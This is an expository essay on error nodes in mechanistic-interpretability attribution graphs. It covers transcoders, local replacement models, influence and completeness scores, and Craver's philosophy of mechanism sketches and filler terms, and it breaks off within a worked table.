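# Error nodes as filler terms: what the unexplained part of an attribution graph does to the explanation

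## Explaining a language model by its parts

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by describing their internal computations. One of its tools is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a language model takes from a particular prompt to a piece of its output. Researchers cannot yet read these steps directly from the model, so they train a more readable copy of some of its components and trace the steps through the copy. They put whatever the copy fails to reproduce into separate entries in the diagram, called error nodes.

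Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who developed the method at the AI company Anthropic, write in *Circuit Tracing* that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". An error node contributes to other nodes, but nothing in the graph contributes to it, and nobody can interpret it. This is one reason they call their circuits a partial description of what the model computes. An attribution graph therefore accounts for some of an output and assigns the rest to error nodes. Whether such a graph explains the output depends on how good the graph is and on what an explanation has to contain, which is a question for the philosophy of science.

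### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts one token at a time. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The vector at each position, known as the residual stream, then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds another vector to it.

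A layer has two main components, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, so the model can use earlier words when it predicts the next one. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers the nonlinear function produces are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

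Because layers only add, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out in full; with normalization (a rescaling step) left aside, it comes to

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the two components at each layer. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a token with a higher logit is a more probable continuation. The sum is what makes the whole approach feasible, since it lets researchers divide a later quantity into contributions from earlier components.

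### From neurons to features

A neuron in a language model often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. By contrast, some neurons in early work on image models seemed to stand for a single visual attribute. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and they can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its concepts. Whatever the cause, a reader can learn very little about what the model is doing from a list of active neurons, even though neurons look like the natural parts to study.

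Researchers look for features, units that are spread over many neurons, are active on few inputs and often have a meaning people can understand. One feature might be active on the word "digital", another on names of sports. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model and for what it stands for in the world. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. The features in an attribution graph are vehicles, and the labels researchers give them are guesses at the content.

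One way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that takes the activations $h$ at one point in the model, expresses them as a combination of a few features from a very large stock, and reconstructs the activations from that combination. Training minimizes

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, $z$ lists how active each feature is, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on activity. A heavier penalty leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read, but the reconstruction gets worse. Some mismatch is thus a price that researchers knowingly pay for readability.

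A sparse autoencoder describes the state of the model at one point. It does not describe how an MLP turned one state into the next, and for that researchers use a transcoder. A transcoder takes the input $x$ of an MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output $y$ by way of sparse features:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}z \approx y.$$

Because the features now stand between the MLP's input and output, they can replace its neurons in an explanation of what the MLP does. In a cross-layer transcoder, the variant that Ameisen and colleagues prefer, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes the explanation much shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the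 cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features of the first layer.

The difference $y - \hat{y}$ is the residual, the part of the computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce. A better transcoder would make it smaller. The residual is unrelated to the residual stream, which is part of every transformer whether or not anyone has trained a transcoder. Both terms are standard, and the survey by Barez and colleagues contains "reconstruction residuals" as well as the residual stream, so a reader has to check which one is meant.

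### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A replacement model is a copy of a language model in which transcoders replace all the MLPs and attention is unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for a small 18-layer language model, with up to 10 million features, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with up to 30 million. The largest replacement model for the 18-layer network had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. The set was harder than average because it included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a copy that disagrees with the original on about half of these prompts is a weak basis for claims about the original. Small errors also accumulate, because each layer of the copy works on input that earlier layers have distorted.

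The remedy is to build a separate copy, called a local replacement model, for each prompt. It keeps the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. It also adds a correction at every layer and token position so that its activations and outputs match the original model's exactly. The error nodes represent these corrections.

With attention and normalization fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear and equals the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight. A feature's total input is the sum of these effects, and the feature becomes active if that input passes a threshold. The attribution graph records the effects as edges. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the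 graph to the nodes with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

The same paper gives a small example, in which the 18-layer model is given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the invented acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these activate features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features, which are active inside acronyms, also promote "DAG".

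Much of the graph's tidiness comes from grouping features. Three features active on "Digital", for instance, respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merge them into one "supernode" because on this prompt it only matters that the word starts with a D. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it acts mainly through attention patterns, which the method takes as given and does not explain.

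They then tested the graph on the original model by reversing the sign of a whole group's activity. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group that promotes "DA". This is causal evidence that the parts depend on one another as the graph shows, but it is rather coarse. They acted on groups rather than single features, held attention fixed, and for each group used the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output. The tests therefore support the direction of the arrows much better than the numbers attached to them.

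### Mechanisms and mechanistic explanation

Most people would say that the three paths explain something about how the model arrives at "DAG". Explanations of this form have been studied closely by the new mechanists, a group of philosophers whose work developed from case studies of biology and neuroscience in the late twentieth century. They were reacting against the view that explaining an event means deriving it from a law of nature. Biologists find out which parts a system has, what the parts do, and how they work together, and seldom derive events from laws.

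Many mechanists have settled on a minimal definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015): a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for it. To explain the phenomenon is to describe the mechanism.

An etiological explanation gives the causal history of a phenomenon: a balloon expands because the temperature rises. A constitutive explanation describes the mechanism underlying the phenomenon. In the balloon, the gas molecules move faster and strike the wall harder.

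Attribution graphs give constitutive explanations. The phenomenon is that the model produces "DAG" from the prompt, and the graph describes what happens in between. Its features are the parts, their activities are raising and lowering one another's input, and the pattern of edges across layers and positions is the organization. Pointing out only that the prompt contains the word "Digital" would also help explain the output, but that explanation would be etiological and would not describe the model's internals.

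The account suits circuit research for reasons beyond the shared vocabulary. Mechanists do not require parts to be compact or ready-made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that components may be spread out, and that what belongs to a mechanism depends on its relevance to the phenomenon. A feature that extends over thousands of neurons can therefore count as a part. The minimal definition also allows a mechanism that works only once, whereas in 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver had defined mechanisms as producing regular changes. This matters for attribution graphs because each one covers a single output on a single prompt.

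The link with intervention is probably the most important. Williams and colleagues say a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they show how one could change or control a phenomenon. The suppression tests on the acronym prompt are interventions of this kind, and a mere list of correlations between features and outputs would give no reason to expect them to succeed.

Under the minimal definition of a mechanism, a table of prompts and completions does not describe one, however long and accurate the table is, because it leaves out the internal causal structure. Mechanists call this kind of description a phenomenal model. Some philosophers object that the concept of a mechanism has become so permissive that nearly everything is one. The objection has some merit, and the minimal definition does not distinguish good descriptions from poor ones.

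Several authors have applied the account to neural networks. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by breaking a capacity down into simpler ones, assigning these to parts of the system, and rebuilding the system from what they have learned. Their main case is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues traced this circuit through five early layers and about 50,000 parameters, and found that detectors of simple patterns combine into detectors of lines and early curves, which combine into detectors of curves. They then built an artificial version by setting its weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Few results in the field are as strong, because the artificial version would be unlikely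 to work if the researchers had merely labelled the parts with the functions they hoped to find.

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, extends the same framework to Anthropic's work on language models and agrees that single neurons are often the wrong parts to choose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and make causal-mechanistic explanation part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should judge a division of a network by how well it serves understanding, prediction and intervention, just as biologists work with organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the one true division of an organism. On this view, the "Digital" supernode can be a legitimate part even though its features could have been grouped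 differently.

Olah and colleagues described the curve circuit in terms of the original network's neurons and weights, whereas an attribution graph, such as the acronym graph, describes the original network through a copy. Wherever the copy does not match the original, the graph has an error node instead of a part with a known activity. Mechanists do not treat every omission as a failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists completeness among the norms of mechanistic explanation, but as a matter of degree that varies with the explanation's purpose. Mechanists also distinguish between kinds of omission. One kind that can be compared to an error node is Craver's "filler terms", words that name a role in a mechanism but leave open what fills it.

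## Mechanism sketches, black boxes and filler terms

Biologists seldom have a complete description of a mechanism, so mechanists have had to work out how to assess incomplete ones. In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Craver arranged models of mechanisms on a continuum according to how much of the relevant detail they contain. Craver covered the same distinctions in the 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, which later authors often cite.

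### From black box to complete description

Phenomenal models, which Craver calls "complete black boxes", are at one end. Snell's law, for example, gives the angle at which light bends as it passes from water into glass, but doesn't explain why it bends. Such models can still predict well. People can use Ptolemy's epicycles to work out where the planets will appear in the night sky, but the epicycles don't explain why the planets move. Craver ranks these models low because people can use them to answer fewer questions about what would happen if conditions changed, and so have less control over the result.

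A mechanism sketch describes some of a mechanism's parts, activities or organization, but leaves gaps. Mechanism schemata are further along the continuum and leave out detail to varying degrees. The ideally complete description, at the far end, includes everything relevant to any aspect of the phenomenon. Craver does not recommend writing one, since it would be too unwieldy for prediction and, for human readers, "utterly unilluminating". Researchers need only pragmatic completeness, which is enough detail to answer the question someone has asked. The question depends on people's interests, but Craver holds that once it is settled, whether a given detail is relevant is an objective fact.

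Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, had earlier defined a sketch in terms of a mechanism's steps. In a complete description, each stage produces the next from start to finish, which they call productive continuity. In a diagram of the form $A \rightarrow B \rightarrow C$, the continuity is in the arrows, each of which stands for an activity such as binding or diffusing. If nobody can name the activity, the explanation has a gap, even if researchers have identified A, B and C. A sketch is a description with such gaps, or one whose lowest-level parts and activities researchers cannot yet supply. The lowest level is wherever researchers in a field choose to stop. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions, so leaving quantum physics out of their diagrams does not create a gap.

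A schema, for Machamer and colleagues, is also an abstract description, but one that researchers can fill in with parts and activities they already know. The diagram in which DNA gives rise to RNA and RNA to protein is a schema because biologists can expand each arrow into many steps. Before they discovered messenger RNA and transfer RNA, the arrow from RNA to protein belonged to a sketch, so a diagram can turn from a sketch into a schema without being redrawn.

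On Craver's continuum, sketches and schemas differ in degree. The earlier test seems more useful, since a very sparse diagram may contain everything anyone needs. Povich similarly says in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology* that a schema should omit only irrelevant detail, whereas a sketch lacks some relevant detail.

Philosophers called incomplete explanations "sketches" before the new mechanists did. Carl Hempel, the best-known defender of the view that explanations derive events from laws, wrote in 1942 that most historians' explanations were "explanation sketches", which vaguely indicated the relevant laws and conditions and needed further research to fill them out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Ernest Nagel similarly took statements about biological function, such as "the heart has the function of pumping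 blood", to be explanation sketches that reduce to another form when spelled out. A mechanism sketch lacks parts and activities rather than laws, but it also guides further work.

### Marked and masked gaps

Scientists can mark a gap in an explanation with an empty box or a question mark in a diagram. They can also hide it, often unintentionally, with a filler term such as "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" or "represent". Filler terms are easy to miss because they are used like ordinary verbs. "This region encodes the memory" has the same form as "sodium ions diffuse into the cell", but a physiologist who can explain how the ions diffuse may have no idea how the region encodes the memory.

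Drawing a diagram does little to stop filler terms from hiding gaps in an explanation. Craver points out that a box labelled with a filler term looks like a real component, and that an arrow can stand for "some-process-we-know-not-what". A label such as "encoding" may well mask a gap that an empty box would mark. Neuroscientists disparagingly call people who produce diagrams like this "boxologists".

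Craver considers a filler term harmless if everybody acknowledges that it is a place-holder for future work, or if scientists could replace it with a part, activity or mechanism that their field already accepts. "Coding" is harmless in genetics for the second reason, since a geneticist can say how a sequence of DNA determines a sequence of amino acids. A filler term does harm when it hides a failure of understanding and people forget that it was provisional. They then have "only an illusion of understanding", and no reason to look for what is missing.

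These conditions imply that a filler term can be harmful or harmless depending on how people use it. The same word can be harmless in one paper and harmful in another, or become harmful over the years as a field gets used to it. A harmless term also need not explain anything. When a geneticist writes "coding", the word abbreviates an existing explanation. A psychologist who writes "encoding" and adds that nobody knows how it works doesn't mislead the reader, but the explanation is still missing.

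Some gaps in a sketch have neither a black box nor a filler term to mark them. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins, which Machamer and colleagues use as an example of an incomplete sketch. It showed the source of energy, the activation of the amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and the place in the cell where they join up. It had no step for putting the amino acids in the right order, and no sign that one was missing. Zamecnik recalled in 1999 that the group had known for years that DNA must have some role, but a reader could not have learned this from the diagram.

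### How "channel" stopped being a filler term

Craver's main example of a filler term that scientists later replaced comes from the study of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse with which nerve cells send signals. At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is at −60 to −70 millivolts relative to the outside. During an action potential, the voltage rises to about +35 millivolts and then drops below its resting value, because the cell's membrane briefly lets through sodium and potassium ions, which carry charge. Physiologists knew this by the early 1950s, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had worked out equations for how the membrane's permeability changes over time, but nobody knew how the membrane changed its permeability.

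In the 1960s some biophysicists began to talk of "channels" that let ions through. Many colleagues distrusted the word. Bertil Hille, one of the biophysicists who used it, recalled that the Biophysical Society debated such ideas every year from 1965 to 1973, and that prominent scientists would stand up and ask anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word had no mechanistic implications. In 1969 Kenneth Cole, a senior figure in the field, wrote to Hille that he worried Hille might be pushing the channel arguments "pretty far".

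Craver describes "channel" at this time as a filler term for an activity or mechanism that someone would name later. The sceptics were in effect insisting on Craver's first condition, that everyone acknowledge the place-holder as one. Hille and Clay Armstrong, however, already used the word for a much more definite hypothesis. They assumed that channels were proteins with water-filled pores, that sodium and potassium had separate channels, that gates opened and closed them, and that certain drugs worked by plugging them. This difference in meaning probably explains why the arguments went on for so long.

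Evidence eventually settled the matter. Biochemists isolated and sequenced the proteins. Physiologists recorded the current through single channels, altered channels by mutation and blocked them with drugs, and others crystallized the proteins and examined them with X-rays. Craver uses this history to illustrate several signs that a part is real: it has a stable cluster of properties, researchers can detect it by independent methods, and they can use it to change other things in the system. It should also exist under the conditions the explanation is about and be relevant to the phenomenon. Detection by independent methods is probably the most important sign, because techniques with different sources of error are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

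The gap in the explanation also closed, because biologists could now describe what the channel does. In the textbook account that Machamer and colleagues follow, part of the sodium channel is a helix with evenly spaced positive charges. As the voltage inside the cell rises, it repels these charges, and the helix turns and opens a pore. Other segments of the protein then move into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium. The account even covers the tiny movement of charge when the channel activates, a by-product with no apparent role in signalling. Craver reports that this movement matches the charge the helix would move by turning.

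Other place-holders have turned out to correspond to nothing. Hodgkin and Huxley tentatively imagined, when they wrote their equations, that three "activation" particles and one "inactivation" particle in the membrane controlled the flow of sodium. They said they had no evidence for this, and no such particles exist. Machamer and colleagues note that scientists sometimes have to abandon a sketch instead of completing it. So using a filler term with proper caution doesn't guarantee that anything in the system corresponds to it.

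### What a sketch can explain

Physiologists had more than a black box before anyone had identified ion channels. They knew that the membrane's permeability changes, that ions flow across it as a result, and that this flow is an electric current. Craver calls this knowledge a sketch and a "partial explanation", since it includes some of the mechanism's components, properties and activities. It explains the shape of the action potential by changes in the currents, but not why the permeability changes when it does.

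"Partial" here means that a sketch accounts for some aspects of a phenomenon and not others, so it can answer only some questions about it. If an experimenter removes sodium from the fluid around a nerve cell, the cell produces no action potentials, and the sketch of the 1950s is enough to explain this, because there is no sodium to flow in. The poison tetrodotoxin also prevents action potentials, but by blocking sodium channels. Someone who had only the sketch could guess that the poison interferes with the flow of sodium but could not explain how. A single figure for the sketch's completeness would not distinguish the two cases. Craver and David Kaplan later tied completeness to particular questions in a standard they call Salmon-completeness.

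### Incomplete and unconfirmed models

Craver uses separate terms for how well a model matches the real mechanism. A how-possibly model is a conjecture about how parts and activities might produce the phenomenon. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that do produce it, and how-plausibly models lie in between.

The scale from how-possibly to how-actually models is distinct from the one from sketch to complete description, although research often moves along both at once. Weiskopf argues in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011) that a how-possibly model may happen to be true, so it must differ from a how-actually model in the evidence for it, not in its accuracy. Craver's wording, on which a how-actually model describes real components, is closer to truth than to evidence, but researchers have only evidence to go on. Povich adds that researchers have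 to change a sketch, by adding details, to make it a fuller description, whereas they need only test a how-possibly model to turn it into a how-actually one.

The early work on proteins shows how far the scales can diverge. In 1954 James Watson adapted an idea of the physicist George Gamow and proposed that RNA has holes of various shapes along its length. Each amino acid fits into a hole of the right shape and then bonds with its neighbours. Unlike Zamecnik's diagram, this model included a step that puts the amino acids in order, with parts and activities capable of doing so. But the model was wrong, and more detail would not have corrected it. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, and biochemists soon found that ribosomal RNA is very similar across species whose DNA differs greatly, so its holes were unlikely to account for so many different proteins. Zamecnik's diagram was right about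 the source of energy and the site where proteins form, but more evidence for the steps it included would not have supplied the crucial one it lacked.

Weiskopf also complains that the word "sketch" covers both false models and models that merely lack detail. Describing the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, as having three parts is coarse but correct. A model that leaves out an important part, or includes one that does not exist, has a more serious fault. The complaint is fair, and "incomplete" by itself is a poor guide to how bad a model is, especially since scientists often leave things out on purpose.

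### Are functional analyses sketches?

Psychologists often explain an ability by breaking it down into simpler ones. For instance, they might explain a child's ability to divide by the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. This is called functional analysis, and it need not mention any part of the brain. Many philosophers of psychology have regarded it as a kind of explanation in its own right. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that functional analyses are mechanism sketches that omit some of the structural aspects of a mechanism. Adding these makes the analysis a full mechanistic explanation. Piccinini's blog post about the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, calls such analyses "elliptical mechanistic explanations".

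According to the mechanism sketch argument, as Rumana (2025) reconstructs it in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, activities and the things that perform them depend on each other, so an explanation that gives only the steps of a process is always incomplete. Critics accept the dependence but deny that it makes the explanation incomplete, since people can describe what happens in a system without describing what it happens to.

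In the same issue of *Synthese*, Weiskopf responds to Craver's earlier work rather than to the joint paper, but also replies to the claim that psychological models are just sketches. One example is JIM, a neural network model of how people recognize objects from simple three-dimensional shapes. Its designers did not know how to compute an object's axes of symmetry, so they entered the values by hand, which makes that step an ordinary black box. JIM also has "fast enabling links", connections with infinite speed that let distant units fire in step. No brain contains such links, but the designers expected to keep them in later versions. Weiskopf therefore calls the links fictions and argues that they differ from filler terms because nobody intends to replace them.

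More generally, if a psychological model is a sketch of a mechanism, then completing it should bring it closer to a description of the brain's parts. Weiskopf thinks that in many cases the added detail would instead describe further functions, which may be spread over many brain regions and match none of them. Yet the elements of such models can pass Craver's own tests for real parts. For example, several models of how people sort things into categories contain attentional gates, which set how much a property such as colour counts. The gates' effects are stable, show up in several kinds of experiment, and change when experimenters reward people for correct answers.

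Povich (2015), in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, argues that JIM is a sketch. Povich agrees that the links are fictions but says they serve as a black box, standing for whatever in the brain ties features together. This seems right, because Weiskopf also accepts that something in the brain does what the links do. The remaining difference is whether anyone plans to replace the links, which depends more on the designers than on the model.

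Povich also cites a brain-imaging experiment by Kenneth Hayworth and Irving Biederman, one of JIM's designers. They showed people pairs of incomplete line drawings of the same object. In some pairs, the two drawings showed the same parts of the object with different lines, and in others they showed different parts. Activity in a region involved in object recognition fell for the pairs that shared parts but not for the others. Activity usually falls when a region responds to the same thing twice, so this region appears to represent parts, as JIM requires. This is decent evidence that one component of the model has a counterpart in the brain, though it leaves open whether the rest do.

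Rumana offers a compromise. Piccinini and Craver's argument holds for explanations of a single piece of behaviour in which everything that made a difference to it counts. It fails for explanations of a general type of behaviour, because organisms with different parts may behave alike for the same functional reasons. It also fails for some narrower questions about a single case. In a 1969 experiment, Saul Sternberg asked people to remember a list of numbers and then say whether a test number had been on it. They took as long to answer when it was on the list as when it was not. If they had stopped searching as soon as they found a match, they would have been faster when the number was there, so Sternberg concluded that they always checked the whole list. This explains why the times were equal rather than different without mentioning any part of the brain.

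## How an error node is built and measured

Researchers can measure the gap at an error node by running the original model, recording each MLP's output, and subtracting the transcoder's output. By contrast, nobody in the 1960s could have measured how much of the action potential the word "channel" left unexplained. The subtraction is simple, but calculating how much of an output a graph accounts for takes several more steps, some of which involve choices that affect the result.

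### The error at one layer and token

At each layer and token position, the error is the residual, the MLP's output minus the transcoder's reconstruction:

$$e = y - \hat{y}.$$

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with $y = (3, -1)$ and $\hat{y} = (2.6, -0.4)$. The error would be $(0.4, -0.6)$, and adding it to the reconstruction would give back $y$. Real vectors have thousands of numbers. There is one error for every layer and position, so a ten-token prompt in a 36-layer model produces 360 error nodes.

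An error node holds its vector as a single piece. The transcoder builds $\hat{y}$ by adding up contributions from features, which researchers can inspect one by one, but nothing divides $e$ in a similar way. With a cross-layer transcoder, features from several layers contribute to each reconstruction:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a_{\ell'},$$

where $a_{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and the matrix converts them into a contribution to layer $\ell$. The error at layer 10 is therefore what the features of the first ten layers jointly fail to reproduce, and it makes little sense to blame any one layer's features for it.

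Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) use the same definition of an error node in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for drawing attribution graphs. They warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the flow through it starts at error nodes.

### Why the corrected copy matches on one prompt

To build a local replacement model, researchers run the original model on the prompt and store every error. They then replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the stored error:

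$$\text{MLP}_{\text{local}}(x) = \text{TC}(x) + e, \qquad e = \text{MLP}(x_0) - \text{TC}(x_0).$$

Here $\text{TC}$ is the transcoder and $x_0$ is the input the MLP received on this prompt. When $x = x_0$, the two transcoder terms cancel and leave $\text{MLP}(x_0)$, the original output.

The match carries through the whole model. The first layer of the copy receives the same embeddings as the original. Its attention patterns and normalization factors are fixed at the original's values, so the corrected transcoder receives the same input as the original MLP and gives the same output. The second layer then starts from the same residual stream, and so on up to the logits. Errors don't accumulate, because each correction cancels the transcoder's error before the next layer receives the result.

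On a different prompt, the stored error is the wrong correction. Suppose the MLP now produces $(1, 2)$ and the transcoder $(1.1, 1.5)$. The right correction would be $(-0.1, 0.5)$. Adding the old one gives $(1.5, 0.9)$, which is further from the MLP's actual output than the uncorrected transcoder output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. The same problem arises if someone keeps the prompt but suppresses a feature, because later MLPs receive new inputs while the errors stay fixed.

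The local replacement model would match the original model's output even if the transcoders were bad, so the match is no evidence of their quality. If every transcoder always output zero, the error would equal $y$ everywhere and the match would still be perfect, but the graph would contain no features. Good transcoders differ from these only in that they leave smaller errors.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) tested copies, with and without error terms, of FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that generates an image in four steps. The researchers trained transcoders for 32 of the model's MLPs. For 512 prompts, they compared the copy's final internal representation of the image with the original's, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Without error terms, the average similarity was 0.78, and the copy's images had roughly the same composition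 and style as the originals but differed in textures and small objects. With error terms, the average was between 0.985 and 1.000, depending on the step at which they made the replacement.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the corrected copy, because Mazur and colleagues used it for only one of the four steps at a time but used the uncorrected copy for all four. The match is mathematically exact and very close in practice. They attribute the remaining mismatch to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which later steps can amplify.

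### Why no edges lead to an error node

Each error is a constant in the local replacement model, so suppressing one feature or all of them leaves every error unchanged. An edge into an error node would represent an effect that does not occur in this model, so error nodes have only outgoing edges.

In the original model, the mismatch $e(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$ depends on the MLP's input $x$, and therefore on the prompt and everything earlier layers have done with it. Error nodes "pop out of nowhere" only in the copy, because the method does not trace the causes that the error has in the original model.

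Researchers could try to trace the causes of an error using gradients, which measure how a small change in one quantity would affect another. Hanna and colleagues note that earlier work on feature circuits used gradients instead of switching features off one at a time, which gave faster but lower-quality estimates. Because an MLP is nonlinear, the estimated effects of earlier nodes on an error would also generally not add up to the error. Ameisen and colleagues' design keeps the sums exact, but tracing stops at the error nodes.

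### How much an error contributes to a feature

The weight of an edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect that one unit of that activation has on the target's input. To find $w_{s \to t}$, researchers take the vectors that the source feature adds to the residual stream and carry them forward to the target's layer and position. Some of the routes stay in the residual stream, and others go through attention heads, whose patterns are fixed. They then measure how far the result points in the direction that the target reads.

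An error node has no activation, so the error vector takes the source's place:

$$A_{e \to t} = e^{\top} J\, v_t.$$

The matrix $J$ combines all the routes from the error node to the target, and $v_t$ is the direction the target reads. In the two-number example, suppose $J$ is the identity and $v_t = (1, -0.5)$. The features behind $\hat{y}$ contribute $2.6 + 0.2 = 2.8$ to the target's input, and the error contributes $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$. The total is 3.5, which equals the contribution of $y$.

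The same is true of every feature in the graph, whose total input, or preactivation, is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

Mazur and colleagues add a constant for the terms in the model and the transcoders that do not depend on the input. Without the error node, the edges in the example would add up to 2.8 and leave 0.7 unaccounted for. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the weights are exact only given the attention patterns and normalization factors on the prompt.

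If a second target reads the direction $(0.6, 0.4)$, the error contributes $0.24 - 0.24 = 0$ to it. The same error thus supplies a fifth of the first feature's input and none of the second's. The error's squared length is 5.2% of $y$'s, and we could not have predicted either result from that figure. A fairly large error may have no effect on the output, while a small one may matter a lot if it points in a direction that an important feature reads.

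### From edges to influence

Most nodes affect the output through other nodes, so researchers need a measure that includes indirect routes. Ameisen and colleagues first replace every edge weight with its absolute value. They then divide each node's incoming weights by their total, so that the resulting shares add up to 1. The matrix $A$ holds these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

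Multiplying the shares along a path gives the path's strength. The matrix $A$ itself covers paths with one edge, $A^2$ covers paths with two, and so on. Adding them all up gives the influence matrix:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Edges only run forwards through the model, so the series stops once it reaches the longest path. The row of $B$ for a logit gives every node's influence on that logit. When a graph has several candidate outputs, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighted by probability.

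Because shares of influence are computed from absolute values, an error node that suppresses a feature still gets a share of the influence on it. Suppose a feature receives $+5$ from another feature and $-4$ from an error node, so that its preactivation is 1. The error gets a share of $4/9$, or 44%, although removing it would make the preactivation five times as large. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero, which would give the error no share. Either convention is fine as long as readers don't treat a share of influence as a share of the feature's activation.

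A node's influence also doesn't show how much it matters to a particular question. Hanna and Ameisen studied how models in the Qwen-3 family continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", because "accountant" follows. They found features for the planned word, and switching these off made the models worse at producing "an". Yet only a modest share of the influence on the output passed through these features. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest passes through features that recognize the need for an article and promote both "a" and "an".

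Likewise, an error node with a small share might have determined which of the two words scored higher, while one with a large share might have promoted both equally. Hanna and colleagues' library partly addresses this by letting users trace the difference between two logits instead of a single logit, so that anything promoting both words equally cancels out.

### Two scores for a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use the influence matrix to calculate two scores. The graph replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens:

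$$R = \frac{\text{influence of tokens}}{\text{influence of tokens} + \text{influence of error nodes}}.$$

Tokens and error nodes are the only nodes without inputs, so every path traced back from the output ends at one or the other. When the shares at each node add up to 1, the denominator is therefore also 1.

The graph completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs instead. If $b_t$ is the influence of node $t$ on the output and $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes, then

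$$C = \frac{\sum_t b_t (1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t b_t}.$$

The logit itself has a weight of 1 in this average.

A constructed example shows how the scores differ. Feature 1 gets 0.8 of its input from a token and 0.2 from an error node. Feature 2 gets 0.7 from feature 1 and 0.3 from a second error node. The logit gets 0.9 from feature 2 and 0.1 from a third error node. The only path from the token to the logit has strength $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.504$, which is the replacement score. The error nodes have influences of 0.126, 0.27 and 0.1, which add up to the remaining 0.496.

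For completeness, each node counts in proportion to its influence:

| Node | Influence on the logit | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Feature 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Feature 1 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 0.504 |
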